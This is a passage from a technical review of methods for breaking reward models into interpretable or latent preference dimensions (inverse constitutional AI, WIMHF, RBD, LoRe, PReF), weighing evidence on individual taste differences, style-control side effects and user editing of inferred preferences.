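They also measured how much the dimensions overlap, using the share of each one's variance that the others can't predict. This averaged 0.84 to 0.90 in the first three domains but only 0.54 for chatbot responses. At 0.54, estimating a person's weight on a dimension takes about 1.9 times (1/0.54) as many choices as it would without overlap. Some of the 15 chatbot dimensions have similar meanings, such as conciseness and efficiency, or actionability and practicality, which may explain the overlap.

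### Principles without weights

In constitutional AI, developers write principles and a language model uses them to judge responses. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reverse this process in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. They start with people's choices and look for a short list of principles, called a constitution, that lets a language model reproduce those choices as accurately as possible.

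A language model reads individual choices and proposes principles that would explain them, such as "select the more polite output". The method clusters similar proposals and keeps one from each cluster. The model then applies each principle separately to the pairs of responses, voting for one response or marking the principle as irrelevant. The method drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones. The top few form the constitution.

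The effect of written principles is hard to test when people's preferences match the model's own. On AlpacaEval, a collection of choices between chatbot answers, GPT-4o usually agreed with people without any principles, and adding them made little difference. The researchers therefore reversed every choice and inferred new principles from 65 of the reversed pairs. On another 65 pairs, GPT-4o reproduced about 66% of the reversed choices with these principles and 27% without them. Given the same principles, GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than guessing, so their effect depends on the model using them.

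Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that a principle can fit people's choices without having caused them, that several constitutions may fit equally well, and that a few principles leave out much of how people decide. Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with inverse constitutional AI on five datasets, taking the top ten features or principles from each method on each dataset. Of WIMHF's 50, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of inverse constitutional AI's 50. With both sets in one regression, 34 of WIMHF's and 21 of inverse constitutional AI's were significant, so each method found something the other missed.

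Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, identified the more basic problem that a constitution lists dimensions but gives no weights. Ben's constitution might include two principles, to prefer correct answers and to prefer short ones. On the vaccine question these principles conflict, because Answer A is more correct and Answer B is shorter. Ben usually picks B, since his weights are 0.5 on correctness and −0.8 on verbosity. Someone with weights of 2.0 and −0.8 would have the same constitution but usually pick A.

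Any method of applying the constitution has to supply the missing weights. Clifford and colleagues compared a language model that reads the whole list of principles with a majority vote in which every principle counts equally. Averaged over three datasets and six models, the language model reproduced 64.5% of choices and the majority vote 60.7%, and the two agreed on only 73.4% of pairs. Some of the language model's accuracy therefore comes from how it weights the principles, which the constitution doesn't record.

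The principles are also ambiguous. When two different models agreed that a principle applied to a pair, they favored the same response about 72% of the time. One model run twice picked the same response both times in 80.5% of cases, so part of the disagreement between models is noise and part comes from reading the words differently. Different models also proposed different principles from the same data.

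Clifford and colleagues, who include two of the original method's inventors, rewrote weak principles using examples where those principles had failed. Agreement between the language model and the majority vote rose to 78.4%, and the majority vote's accuracy rose to 64.6%, close to the language model's 65.5%. An auditor could then use the majority vote, whose weights are visible, with almost no loss of accuracy. But rewriting hardly changed how often different models interpreted a principle the same way.

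### What the AI brings with it

All these methods rely on AI for their words, but at different points.

| Method | Source of the dimensions | What scores a response | Do choices shape the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIMHF | Differences between embeddings | Learned feature | No |
| SARM | Activations on web text | Learned feature | Only through the retrained lower layers |
| Canonical basis | AI explanations of votes | AI labels | Yes |
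| Weights to Words | AI reasons for either option | Direction fitted to AI judgments | No |
| Inverse constitutional AI | AI explanations of choices | AI judge | Yes |

If GPT-5 misdescribes a WIMHF feature, the feature still exists, and a better description can replace the bad one. But in methods that begin with AI-written reasons, a preference the AI never mentions can't become a dimension. The 15 dimensions that Weights to Words found for chatbot responses include sustainability and historical context, but not correctness or safety.

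A fluent explanation of a choice is also weak evidence of why someone made it. Weights to Words asks a model for reasons to pick each of two options, and the model gives both. GPT-4o could presumably have explained many of the Chatbot Arena votes just as well if the other answer had won.

The AI may also be biased toward respectable reasons. The largest effect WIMHF found on Chatbot Arena is that voters dislike refusals, often in pairs where the other answer was sexual or harmful. Relabeling such pairs made a reward model safer. The ten leading principles from inverse constitutional AI included neither this preference nor the one for headings and lists, but they did include vaguer ones, such as addressing the request with creativity and clarity. Likewise, GPT-4o attributes almost half of all votes to clarity, but some of those voters may have just liked the formatting.

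The wording can also favor one side. Weights to Words describes the opposite of "concise" as "wordy", with "excessive elaboration and tangents", and the opposite of "in-depth" as "superficial". Ana, who mildly enjoys detail, would hardly recognize herself in "wordy", and Ben wouldn't choose "superficial". An AI judge that reads such descriptions may decide that a long, useful answer isn't wordy, because "wordy" sounds like a fault.

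Developers can test for some of this by swapping the winner and loser in a random half of the pairs and asking the AI for reasons again. Any dimension that appears just as often after the swap reflects the responses and the AI more than people's choices. Developers can also repeat the process with a model from another company, or start from the explanations that raters in Community Alignment wrote themselves. People often misjudge their own reasons, but these explanations at least come from the person who made the choice.

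## How much real disagreement does each kind of basis capture?

Researchers have used "coverage" to mean three things: how much of the variation between responses a basis describes, how many choices it helps predict, and how much of the difference between people it captures. Only the third measures disagreement, because a basis can score high on either of the first two without capturing any disagreement between people.

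### Variation, prediction and disagreement

Wojtowicz and colleagues found that their 15 named dimensions capture 6.2% of the variance in chatbot responses. This figure describes differences between texts, not differences in people's preferences, because measures of variation between responses don't involve raters.

Measures of predictable choice use raters' choices but treat all raters alike. For example, *PEBS* (2026) trains one reward model on the choices of 1,113 PRISM participants and tests it on 278 others. The model predicts 64.0% of their choices without information about them as individuals, so its success comes from shared tastes.

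To measure differences between people, researchers have to compare predictions with and without the personal part of a model:

gain from personal weights = accuracy with own weights − accuracy with shared weights

On the vaccine question, Ana's and Ben's own weights predict 78% of their choices, while a single reward predicts 53%, so the gain is 25 percentage points. A stricter test gives each rater somebody else's weights. If those predict the rater's choices equally well, the weights don't capture anything specific to that rater.

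On 66,540 held-out pairs from Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that a rule based only on word count was right 50.8% of the time. Raters may not care about length, or about half may prefer long answers and half short ones. Overall accuracy is the same in both cases, but personal weights would help only in the second.

| What the study measured | Study | Basis | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
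| Variation between responses | Wojtowicz and colleagues | Named | None |
| Predictable choice | *PEBS*, pooled model | None | Real |
| Predictable choice | Movva and colleagues, all features | Learned, then named | Real |
| Differences between communities | Li and colleagues | Named | Real |
| Differences between individuals | Shenfeld and colleagues, main tests | Latent | Simulated |
| Preference for personalized answers | Shenfeld and colleagues, volunteers | Latent | Real |
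| Differences between individuals | Barreto and colleagues | Latent | Simulated |
| Differences between individuals | Dong and colleagues | None | Five real, the rest simulated |
| Differences between individuals | Eldagla and colleagues | Latent | Real, plus simulated controls |
| Differences between individuals | Movva and colleagues, personal weights | Learned, then named | Real |

The table omits the 89% of "preference variation" that Vodrahalli and colleagues reported, because that figure is a share of AI-written reasons. It also omits the gains that Wang and colleagues got from sparse experts, because most came from adapting to one attribute at a time and none came from adapting to individual people.

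Li and colleagues found small differences between real communities. The correlation between a comment's length and its score was 0.12 in AskHistorians and −0.06 in HighQualityGifs. These figures don't measure differences between members of the same community.

### Simulated raters

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF mainly on simulated users. A language model played 84 users and made 100 choices as each one. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF's AUC was 10 to 15% higher than a single reward model's. After 20 answers, PReF's personalized responses beat the original model's responses 85% of the time, compared with 80% for VPL and 61% for PAL.

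This shows that PReF can find disagreement when there is a lot of it, but the researchers chose how much there would be. Every attribute split the users who cared about it evenly, so a single reward model was unlikely to predict their preferences well.

Their PRISM test has a similar limitation, since GPT-4o simulated participants' choices from their survey answers. With 40 choices per user, adding dimensions beyond six brought little improvement. This plateau may reflect how GPT-4o simulates different people rather than how many ways people's tastes differ. A larger basis also needs more choices per person, so the best size might increase with more than 40 choices each.

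AI is a doubtful substitute for human raters here. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) compares automatic judgments of personalized answers with human ratings. Several trained reward models reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the human ratings, where 1 means the same ordering, and strong language models such as GPT-5.4 did about as well. Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the raters, since even trained human annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

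Barreto and colleagues avoided AI judgments by building raters from 13 features that a program can compute, such as length and the number of adverbs. Each rater likes or dislikes each feature and always picks the response with the higher total score. This allows 2¹³ = 8,192 raters. They tested their reward-feature model on 500 raters who weren't in the training data. Given ten choices from each rater, a version with 32 learned features predicted about 70% of the remaining choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten choices in a prompt, did no better than guessing.

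In one comparison, an ordinary reward model was trained without rater codes, and only its final layer was refitted to each new rater. It did no better than the same model without adaptation. Its embeddings, trained on pooled choices, had apparently lost much of the information about how these raters differed. This bears on two other latent bases, LoRe and RBD, which both use frozen embeddings from a reward model of this kind.

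In another experiment, "Modelling groups of real users", Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as raters, eight for one dataset and ten for another. These models learned from human choices, but each averages over many people. To ensure enough disagreement, the researchers kept only the examples where at least three raters differed from the majority. The reward-feature model then matched or beat its rivals in most cases. The researchers expected a larger advantage with real individuals, but they didn't test any.

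### Real annotators and volunteers

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong and colleagues compared eight ways of personalizing a reward model on three datasets. None of the methods is a weighted basis, but the results show how much the outcome depends on the raters.

| Dataset | Raters | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Simulated, with opposite instructions | 100% | 98% |
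| Personal-LLM | Eight reward models | 87% | 16% |
| TL;DR | Five human annotators | 49% | 27% |

When raters strongly disagreed, the gap between the best and worst methods reached 36%. On TL;DR, where people compared summaries of Reddit posts, nearly all the methods, including a single reward model for everyone, scored about the same. The exception, a method that puts a rater's earlier choices into a prompt, did worst on all three datasets.

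Five annotators are too few to represent anybody else, and summaries leave less room for taste than open conversation. The 49% disagreement rate also overstates how much their tastes differ. If all five had identical tastes and each chose wrongly by mistake on 13% of pairs, they would still disagree on half the pairs. But they would split three to two on only about 13%, compared with the 27% observed. So either some pairs were hard to choose between or the annotators' tastes did differ.

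Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, who each compared pairs of answers to 30 prompts. PReF used the first 15 choices to fit each volunteer's weights. For the other 15 prompts, volunteers chose between a GPT-4o answer and a version of that answer rewritten to suit their weights. They preferred the rewritten answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

This result is encouraging, particularly because the basis came from simulated users. The study shows that the rewritten answers were better, but not that personalization made them better, because no volunteer received answers written for a different volunteer. If most of the 28 volunteers liked warmer or shorter answers than GPT-4o usually gives, making the same change for everyone could also have won 67% of the time.

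The published interval extends 9.6 points to either side of 67%, whereas with 420 independent choices it would extend about 4.5. The extra width suggests that some volunteers benefited much more from the rewriting than others.

### Two hundred real raters

Eldagla and colleagues ran the test that PReF's study lacks. They fitted RBD to 200 English-language raters from Community Alignment, with 1 to 20 dimensions and five random seeds. They then set every rater's deviation to zero and measured the loss in accuracy.

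The existing reward model that supplied the embeddings predicted 64.0% of held-out choices. RBD's shared direction raised this by about 3 points. The per-user terms changed it by −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19, so the whole improvement came from tastes the raters shared.

Eldagla and colleagues tested two ways their own setup could have hidden a personal effect. The penalty on deviations might have been too strong, so they tried nine strengths, including no penalty at all. With no penalty, the per-user terms made a difference of −0.12 points, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Raters might also have supplied too few choices, so the researchers looked separately at the 141 raters with at least 200 pairs and the 37 with at least 250, and found that personal weights helped neither group.

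They then fitted the basis to 140 raters and adapted it to the remaining 60, using a few pairs from each.

| Pairs from the new rater | Shared direction only | With fitted deviation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adaptation never helped. With five pairs, the model has to set eight weights from five answers, so it mostly fits noise. The shared direction worked as well for these new raters as for the raters who supplied the training data.

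PRISM gave the same result with many more raters and far less data per rater. Among 1,029 participants, the shared direction predicted 63.3% of held-out choices on one split, compared with 59.0% for the existing reward model. Fitting a separate direction to each participant did not reliably improve prediction, and a participant's own direction predicted their choices no better than one fitted to someone else.

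Accuracy is an insensitive measure of how much disagreement a basis captures, because it changes only when the model predicts a different winner. If Ana's personal weights lower her predicted chance of choosing a response from 80% to 60%, the model still predicts that she will choose it. With one dimension, a rater's deviation can affect accuracy only by making their total weight negative, which reverses all of their predictions. This happened in 13 of 1,000 fits.

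The standard deviation of 0.19 also covers only variation between fits, not variation due to which raters and pairs were in the test. If the full model and the shared direction picked different winners in 5% of the 9,010 test pairs, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.24 points. The experiment makes a gain of several points from personalization very unlikely, but it can't rule out a gain of a few tenths of a point.

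### What the planted tastes rule out

Eldagla and colleagues tested RBD on data in which they had planted personal tastes, because a method that could never detect such tastes would also produce a gain of zero.

One test used 60 artificial raters with preferences over ten concepts. At least two raters disagreed on 37% of the distinct response pairs. On one split, a single direction for everyone predicted 52% of held-out choices, while each rater's own direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four seeds, a rater's own direction beat another rater's by 40 points, compared with roughly zero on the real data. Even here, RBD often failed to distinguish similar raters. About half of the fitted directions were closer to another rater's true direction than to their own rater's.

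The other test used real PRISM embeddings with about 15 pairs per person. The researchers picked a direction and replaced the existing preference along it with an artificial one, so that half the users liked whatever lay in that direction and half disliked it. RBD's accuracy was 54% without the artificial preference and 83% with it, so about 15 pairs per person can be enough for RBD to learn a preference like this.

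But the planted preference was very strong, at half the typical length of the difference between two embeddings. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two responses usually differ along a random direction by only 1/64 of that length, so the planted difference was about 32 times larger than usual. The only other strength tested was eight times larger, so we don't know how weak a preference could be before RBD missed it.

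Both tests also placed the tastes directly in the embeddings. In the first, a rater's choices depended on where a response's embedding lay along each concept's direction. The tests therefore can't show whether the embeddings encode what real people disagree about. If two raters differ over irony and the embedding barely encodes it, RBD would miss the difference, however many choices they made. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that weaker or differently encoded preferences may exist.

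### The fault in LoRe's released code

LoRe's published results are unusable as evidence because of a fault in its released code, which Eldagla and colleagues found while preparing their comparison. Those results show large gains from personal weights on real raters, and so appear to contradict RBD's.

The code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list with one item. When it turned both into input for the language model, the rejected response kept the list's punctuation, so it began with a square bracket and a quotation mark. A model could identify the chosen response in every pair, in both the training and held-out data, by checking which response lacked that punctuation.

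With the formatting fault, held-out accuracy was about 98%. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses identically, it fell to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model. The fault had also made every dimension of the basis converge on the direction that detected brackets. This gave all raters practically the same reward, so the model scored 98% while capturing almost no differences between them.

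Bose and colleagues did not publish the 98% figure, but they told Eldagla and colleagues privately that the preprocessing problem explains why their published accuracies differ from the corrected ones. Bose and colleagues also used the same embeddings to compare LoRe with VPL and PAL, so those comparisons are probably unreliable too.

LoRe can pull its basis towards the direction that the existing reward model uses to score responses, but because of another error, the code had loaded a column from an unrelated internal layer instead. Eldagla and colleagues also fixed this and ran both methods on the same data.

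On Community Alignment, the corrected LoRe scored 3.2 points below the existing reward model. It reached 99.5% on its training pairs but only about 61% on new ones, so it had largely memorized the training data. RBD reached 72.5% on its training pairs and 67% on new ones. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the gap to RBD's penalties, which they tuned on separate validation data. They ran LoRe without its regularization towards the existing model, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a well-regularized LoRe would do worse.

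### Personal weights on a named feature

Movva and colleagues reached a more positive result on Community Alignment with WIMHF's AI-described features. They first asked which features divide raters. For each feature, they fitted a separate weight for every rater with enough data. These weights would differ even if everyone had the same taste, because each contains estimation error, so the researchers estimated how much of the spread was real. The principle is

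real variance = variance of fitted weights − variance due to error

If the fitted weights had a standard deviation of 0.50 and the typical error was 0.27, the real standard deviation would be 0.42.

The table gives the five features with the largest real spread. The most divisive is a preference for prose over lists, where Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters go against the majority. We can work out the shares for the other features by assuming that weights follow a normal distribution.

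| Feature | Average weight | Real spread | Raters with the opposite taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of an itemized list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Drafts in prose, without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Practical suggestions, without ethical or social critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |

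On most of these features, raters differ more in how strongly they feel than in which side they take. For the least divisive features, such as whether an answer mentions food, the spread was only 0.07 or 0.08. When the researchers split the raters in half, both groups gave similar rankings of the features, so the differences in spread aren't just noise.

Some weights also varied between groups. The weight on spiritual reflections depended on political views, and the weight on prose depended on age, education and gender. According to the paper's test, the probability of such a large political difference arising by chance was about 1 in 10¹³. That figure is probably too small, because the test appears to treat every choice as independent even though each rater made many choices.

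Movva and colleagues tested whether personal weights improve predictions. They first fitted shared weights to data from raters with fewer than 100 annotations. For each of the more active raters, they then used up to 16 of that person's conversations to adjust only the weight on prose, moving it from the shared value only as far as the person's choices justified. With 16 conversations, AUC on the rater's other conversations rose by up to 1.1%, a statistically significant gain.

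### Can both results be right?

RBD and WIMHF used the same dataset, but their tests differ in almost every other way. Zhang and colleagues had told the dataset's raters to follow their own opinions rather than an outside standard.

| | RBD | WIMHF |
|---|---|---|
| Raters tested | 200, each with at least 50 pairs | Raters with 100 or more annotations |
| Data on each rater | Median of 225 pairs, about 60% for training | Up to 16 conversations for training |
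| Dimensions | 1 to 20, learned from choices | 31 described features, found without choices |
| Personal weights | One per dimension | One, on prose or lists |
| Source of the shared part | The same raters | Less active raters |
| Measure | Accuracy | AUC |
| Gain from personal weights | −0.07 points ± 0.19 | Up to 1.1% |

RBD may not have had much more data on each person. Raters in Community Alignment pick one response from four, and each choice can give three pairs, so 225 pairs may come from only about 75 choices. The median rater made 67 choices in 26 conversations, so 16 conversations contain roughly 40 choices.

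Part of the difference may come from the measure. AUC depends on how the model ranks pairs by confidence, so it can improve even if every predicted winner stays the same. Suppose the model predicts a 70% chance that a rater will choose the first response in each of two pairs, and in one pair it does so only because that response is a list. If this rater barely cares about lists, a personal weight might lower that prediction to 55%. The predicted winner doesn't change, but the model now correctly ranks this pair as less certain than the other.

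This probably isn't the whole explanation. If the model's scores follow bell curves, a 1.1-point rise in AUC corresponds to a rise of about 0.8 points in accuracy. RBD's test would probably have detected a gain of that size.

WIMHF also had an easier task. It already had a feature for prose and lists, found by comparing responses, and had to learn only one number about each person. RBD had to learn the dimension itself from the choices of 200 people while estimating everyone's weights on it. Each dimension has 4,096 entries, so RBD could easily miss a modest difference in taste. If this is the main reason for RBD's result, the result shows how hard it is to learn a basis from people's choices, and real differences in taste remain to be found.

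But some of WIMHF's gain may not reflect individual taste. Its shared weights came from less active raters, and the test used more active ones. If active raters as a group liked lists more, adjusting each person's weight would improve predictions even if those raters all had the same taste. Swapping weights between active raters would reveal this, but Movva and colleagues don't report such a test.

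Raters also wrote their own prompts, so a personal weight in WIMHF could reflect what someone asks about instead of what they like. WIMHF's features describe only how two responses differ, and each feature's weight is the same for every topic. A list suits a travel itinerary better than advice about grief, so someone who mostly asks about grief may seem to dislike lists in general. RBD is less exposed to this problem because its embeddings represent the prompt as well as the response.

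The most likely interpretation is that Community Alignment's raters do differ, most clearly over formatting, but that accounting for these differences improves predictions only slightly over using shared tastes alone.

### Evidence from other models, and a missing comparison

A latent basis can also track real people's views when they disagree strongly. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) uses surveys in which people rated statements and explained their views in writing. It learns a 20-dimensional space for each topic and predicts that people prefer statements close to their own explanations in that space. On two surveys about abortion, closeness and ratings had a correlation above 0.7 in a validation group.

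For each statement, the analysis left out whatever the person had written about it, so the model couldn't just match an explanation to the statement it explained. But the correlation pools all people and statements, so statements that nearly everyone liked may account for some of it. Written explanations also reveal far more about a person than a few choices between chatbot answers.

On PRISM and Chatbot Arena, *P-GenRM* (2026) reports gains from a different kind of model, which writes a scoring scheme for each user before judging responses. The 8-billion-parameter version beat the best earlier method by 2.77% on average, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so by 1.99%. These gains are a reason not to take RBD's result as proof that PRISM's participants have the same tastes. However, a model that reasons about each response may also judge quality better in general, and a comparison with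 other methods can't separate that effect from the benefit of adapting to each user.

No published study appears to fit a named basis and a latent basis to the same real raters and compare what personal weights add to each. Shenfeld and colleagues ran a similar test using instructions that PRISM participants had written about how a chatbot should behave. Responses that followed these instructions beat unpersonalized ones 61.9% of the time, while PReF's responses did so 80.2% of the time after ten choices. But a language model simulated the people who made those choices and judged the responses, so PReF learned from the same kind of simulated person that later judged it, while the instructions came from real people.

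Community Alignment would allow a proper comparison, because many of its prompts have responses that at least ten people judged. Researchers could fit both kinds of basis to the same training choices, then test each rater's own weights against shared weights and against another rater's. Since raters would judge identical responses, researchers wouldn't mistake differences in what people ask about for differences in taste.

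## What can a user or an auditor see and change?

Breaking a reward into dimensions also lets people inspect and adjust it. A user may set their own weights or correct what a model has inferred about them, and an auditor may check what the weights do.

| Task | Example | What the basis has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Setting weights | Ana turns down "verbosity" | Dimensions she understands, with effects she can foresee |
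| Correcting an inference | Ben reads "you dislike detail" and disagrees | Statements he can recognize as true or false |
| Auditing | An outsider checks whether anyone's weights reward flattery | Access to the rewards, and responses that test them |

### Turning down verbosity

ChatGPT's users already have similar controls. In December 2025, OpenAI added settings for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji, each of which can be set to More, Default or Less, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025). OpenAI says the settings affect only tone and style, not capabilities, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reports. The settings probably work like custom instructions rather than by reweighting a reward model, but with either kind of control, users need to know whether turning down one trait also changes others.

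Suppose Ana is short of time, so she lowers her weight on verbosity from 0.2 to −0.8 and leaves her weight on correctness at 1.0. The chatbot drafts several answers to her vaccine question and shows her the one with the highest reward.

| | Correctness | Verbosity | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, complete and long | 4 | 3 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Answer B, short, skips a step | 3 | 1 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
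| Answer C, complete and short | 4 | 1 | 4.2 | 3.2 |

If the chatbot can write C, Ana gets what she asked for. If it drafts only A and B, she now gets B and loses a point of correctness, even though she didn't change the weight on correctness. This side effect comes from which answers are available, so it can occur even if both scores measure exactly what they are named for.

We can make this more precise for a chatbot trained to maximize reward, minus β times a penalty for departing from its original behavior. For a small change in one weight,

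change in average correctness ≈ change in verbosity weight × covariance of correctness and verbosity / β

where the covariance is over the answers that the chatbot currently gives to the prompt. If it gives A and B equally often, the covariance is 0.5. With β at 1, lowering the verbosity weight by 0.2 then lowers average correctness by about 0.1. Correlations in a rating dataset are a poor guide to this covariance because they mix answers to different prompts. The correlation of 0.06 between verbosity and helpfulness in *HelpSteer2* doesn't mean that Ana can cut verbosity for free.

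### How much else moves

Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, measured such side effects by adding one style word to a prompt. Three language models answered with and without the instruction, and an AI judge decided which answer showed more of each of 12 traits. The judge found the concise answer more expert in 25.6% of pairs and more helpful in 23.2%, where 50% would mean no effect. The judge was a small model that may treat length as a sign of expertise, so human readers might see a smaller loss.

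When asking for one trait weakened another, asking for both didn't work well. When Llama 3 was told to be concise, its answer was the more concise one in 81.2% of pairs and the more expert one in 28.1%. When it was told to be both concise and expert, the figures were 48.2% and 70.9%, almost the same as when it was told only to be expert. But some traits do combine. When told to be curious and empathetic, the same model gave the more curious answer in 93.4% of pairs and the more empathetic one in 87.8%.

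A word count can't be disputed the way an AI judge's idea of "expert" can. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, used only attributes that a program can compute: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They had language models rewrite texts, then measured both how far each text overshot or fell short in the requested direction and how far it moved sideways. For Llama 3.3 70B, sideways movement was typically 0.72 of the total distance moved. That figure exaggerates the side effects, because each request named three attributes. A model that changed only one of three equally weighted attributes would score 0.82, even though it changed nothing it wasn't asked to change.

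Their analysis of two attributes is clearer. When users asked for text that was harder to read and didn't mention formality, the model also made it more formal. Requests that went against this tendency, such as harder to read but less formal, produced larger errors than requests that went along with it (0.535 compared with 0.404). More detailed prompts hardly reduced the side effects. Reinforcement learning on a smaller model cut the total error from 0.300 to 0.119, but the sideways share stayed about the same (0.147 before and 0.160 after). The untrained model had an unfair advantage on that measure because it copied the source text unchanged 13% of the time, which has no side effects.

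The broadest measurements of side effects come from activation steering, which adds a direction to a language model's internal activations while it writes. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviors, one at a time, and had an AI judge score the outputs on 67 behaviors. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviors showed a statistically significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points.

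Verbosity is especially awkward to control. In Ong and colleagues' data, initiative, depth of explanation and step-by-step support rise together while conciseness falls, or the reverse, and this pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the effects. Response length explains at most 19% of the effects, so the pattern isn't only due to longer answers having room for more.

The effects can also run in opposite directions. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had opposite signs. The covariance formula can't produce this, because the covariance of two attributes is the same in either order. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. An auditor therefore has to test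 each control on the system that people use. Replacing prompts with activation steering wouldn't avoid the problem. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combined eleven kinds of side effect and found no steering method that clearly beat a plain prompt on the trade-off.

Most of this evidence concerns prompts and activations, not weights in a reward. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did change the weights, and found that giving a quality more weight can make that quality worse. It trained language models to write process models, which are formal descriptions of workflows, using a reward with three quality dimensions. Giving syntax 60% of the weight lowered a Llama model's syntax score from 0.926 to 0.662. With a Qwen model, reweighting partly worked but also changed other qualities.

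Companies have also run into side effects in their products. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to reduce verbosity to the standing prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the tool write worse code, and the company withdrew it four days later. Anthropic's own tests at first failed to reproduce the problems users reported from this and other changes. Asking for a professional tone, which many businesses do by default, also has side effects. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), that instruction reduced the comprehensiveness of answers by 12 to 20% and their word count by 17 to 34%, although it placed no limit on length.

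Users may also understand an attribute's name differently from how the score measures it. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and colleagues compared what PRISM participants said mattered to them with how they rated responses. People who prioritized an attribute favored responses from models that other participants saw as strong on it, but not responses with higher computed scores for it. Requests about length matched ratings better. Participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the request came from an earlier conversation. A control labeled "shorter" is therefore more likely to do what the user expects than one labeled "factual", which may change a score that the user wouldn't recognize as factuality.

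### A control without a name

If a developer offers Ana "factor 2", she can judge it only by examples. The chatbot could answer her vaccine question three times, with weights of −1, 0 and 1 on that factor, and let her compare the answers. Examples also help with named controls. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* shows how ChatGPT might answer a request for job interview tips with each setting turned up or down.

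Unlike a name, examples can show a factor's side effects. If shorter answers leave out a step, Ana can see this in the examples, but she couldn't tell it from the word "verbosity". But a few examples can't show her what the factor does on other prompts. A factor that favors lists may improve interview tips and spoil an answer about grief. She may also see a pattern that isn't there, since annotators found patterns in most lists of examples from random directions.

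Refitting can change the axes, so Ana's saved weight of −0.8 on factor 2 could come to represent a preference she never chose. To prevent this, the developer has to store her full reward direction and compute her new weights from it.

Ana can choose between pairs of answers, as PReF's volunteers did, and let the fitting procedure set the weights on the raw factors for her. A developer can also add a named control that adjusts the unnamed factors. Luo and colleagues took sets of test pairs with a known subject, such as safety or reasoning, and fitted weights over their 100 unnamed heads to each set, which gives each subject its own list of weights. A developer could likewise fit weights to pairs of long and short answers and let one control marked "shorter" move all the factors together. This control would still need the same tests for side effects as a named attribute.

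### Correcting what the model inferred

Most people won't set ten weights by hand, but they may notice when a model gets their preferences wrong. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two experiments with preregistered hypotheses. In one, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch. Both used the ten-dimensional bases from Weights to Words, with dimensions such as privacy and tradition for the dilemmas, and humor and suspense for the films.

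Each participant made 20 choices under one of three conditions. One group only made choices, while the other two also saw three inferences after every choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One of these two groups could affirm or remove each inference, and the other could adjust it on a five-level scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

The inferences describe the option a person just chose, so they are often wrong about the person. Someone who picks an action comedy may see inferences that they love action and that they love humor. The film has both, so the choice alone can't show which one they wanted. If they picked it for the jokes, they can remove the inference about action.

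The model averages these answers into a target for each weight, then fits the weights by minimizing

loss on choices + (λ/2) × |w|² + (μ/2) × |w − target|²

A larger μ makes the fit rely more on the edits and less on the choices. To measure accuracy, the researchers fitted each person's weights to 19 of their 20 choices and predicted the one left out, repeating this for every choice. They did this with the values of λ and μ used during the sessions, and again with settings tuned afterwards on other participants. The table gives the gains in percentage points, and "n.s." marks a gain or loss that was not statistically significant.

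| | Dilemmas, tuned | Dilemmas, as run | Films, tuned | Films, as run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named basis instead of random directions | +8.1 | +7.3 | +6.8 | +4.6 |
| Adding edits: affirm or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7 (n.s.) | +0.1 (n.s.) |
| Adding edits: five levels | +2.3 | +1.1 (n.s.) | +2.6 | +0.5 (n.s.) |

The named basis gains a lot over random directions, but random directions are a weak baseline. Ten random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions capture 0.24% of the variance on average, compared with about 15% for the named ones. On films, principal components did about as well as the named directions, although they have no names. The gain in the first row therefore comes mostly from picking directions along which the options differ, not from the names.

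Naming the attributes in words lets users edit them, but the edits had mixed results. They helped in three of four cases with tuned settings, but only one of the four gains was significant with the settings participants actually used, which gave the edits too much weight. Edits helped most after the first few choices and helped less as participants made more. A company that wanted the larger gains would need a pilot study to set μ for its own product.

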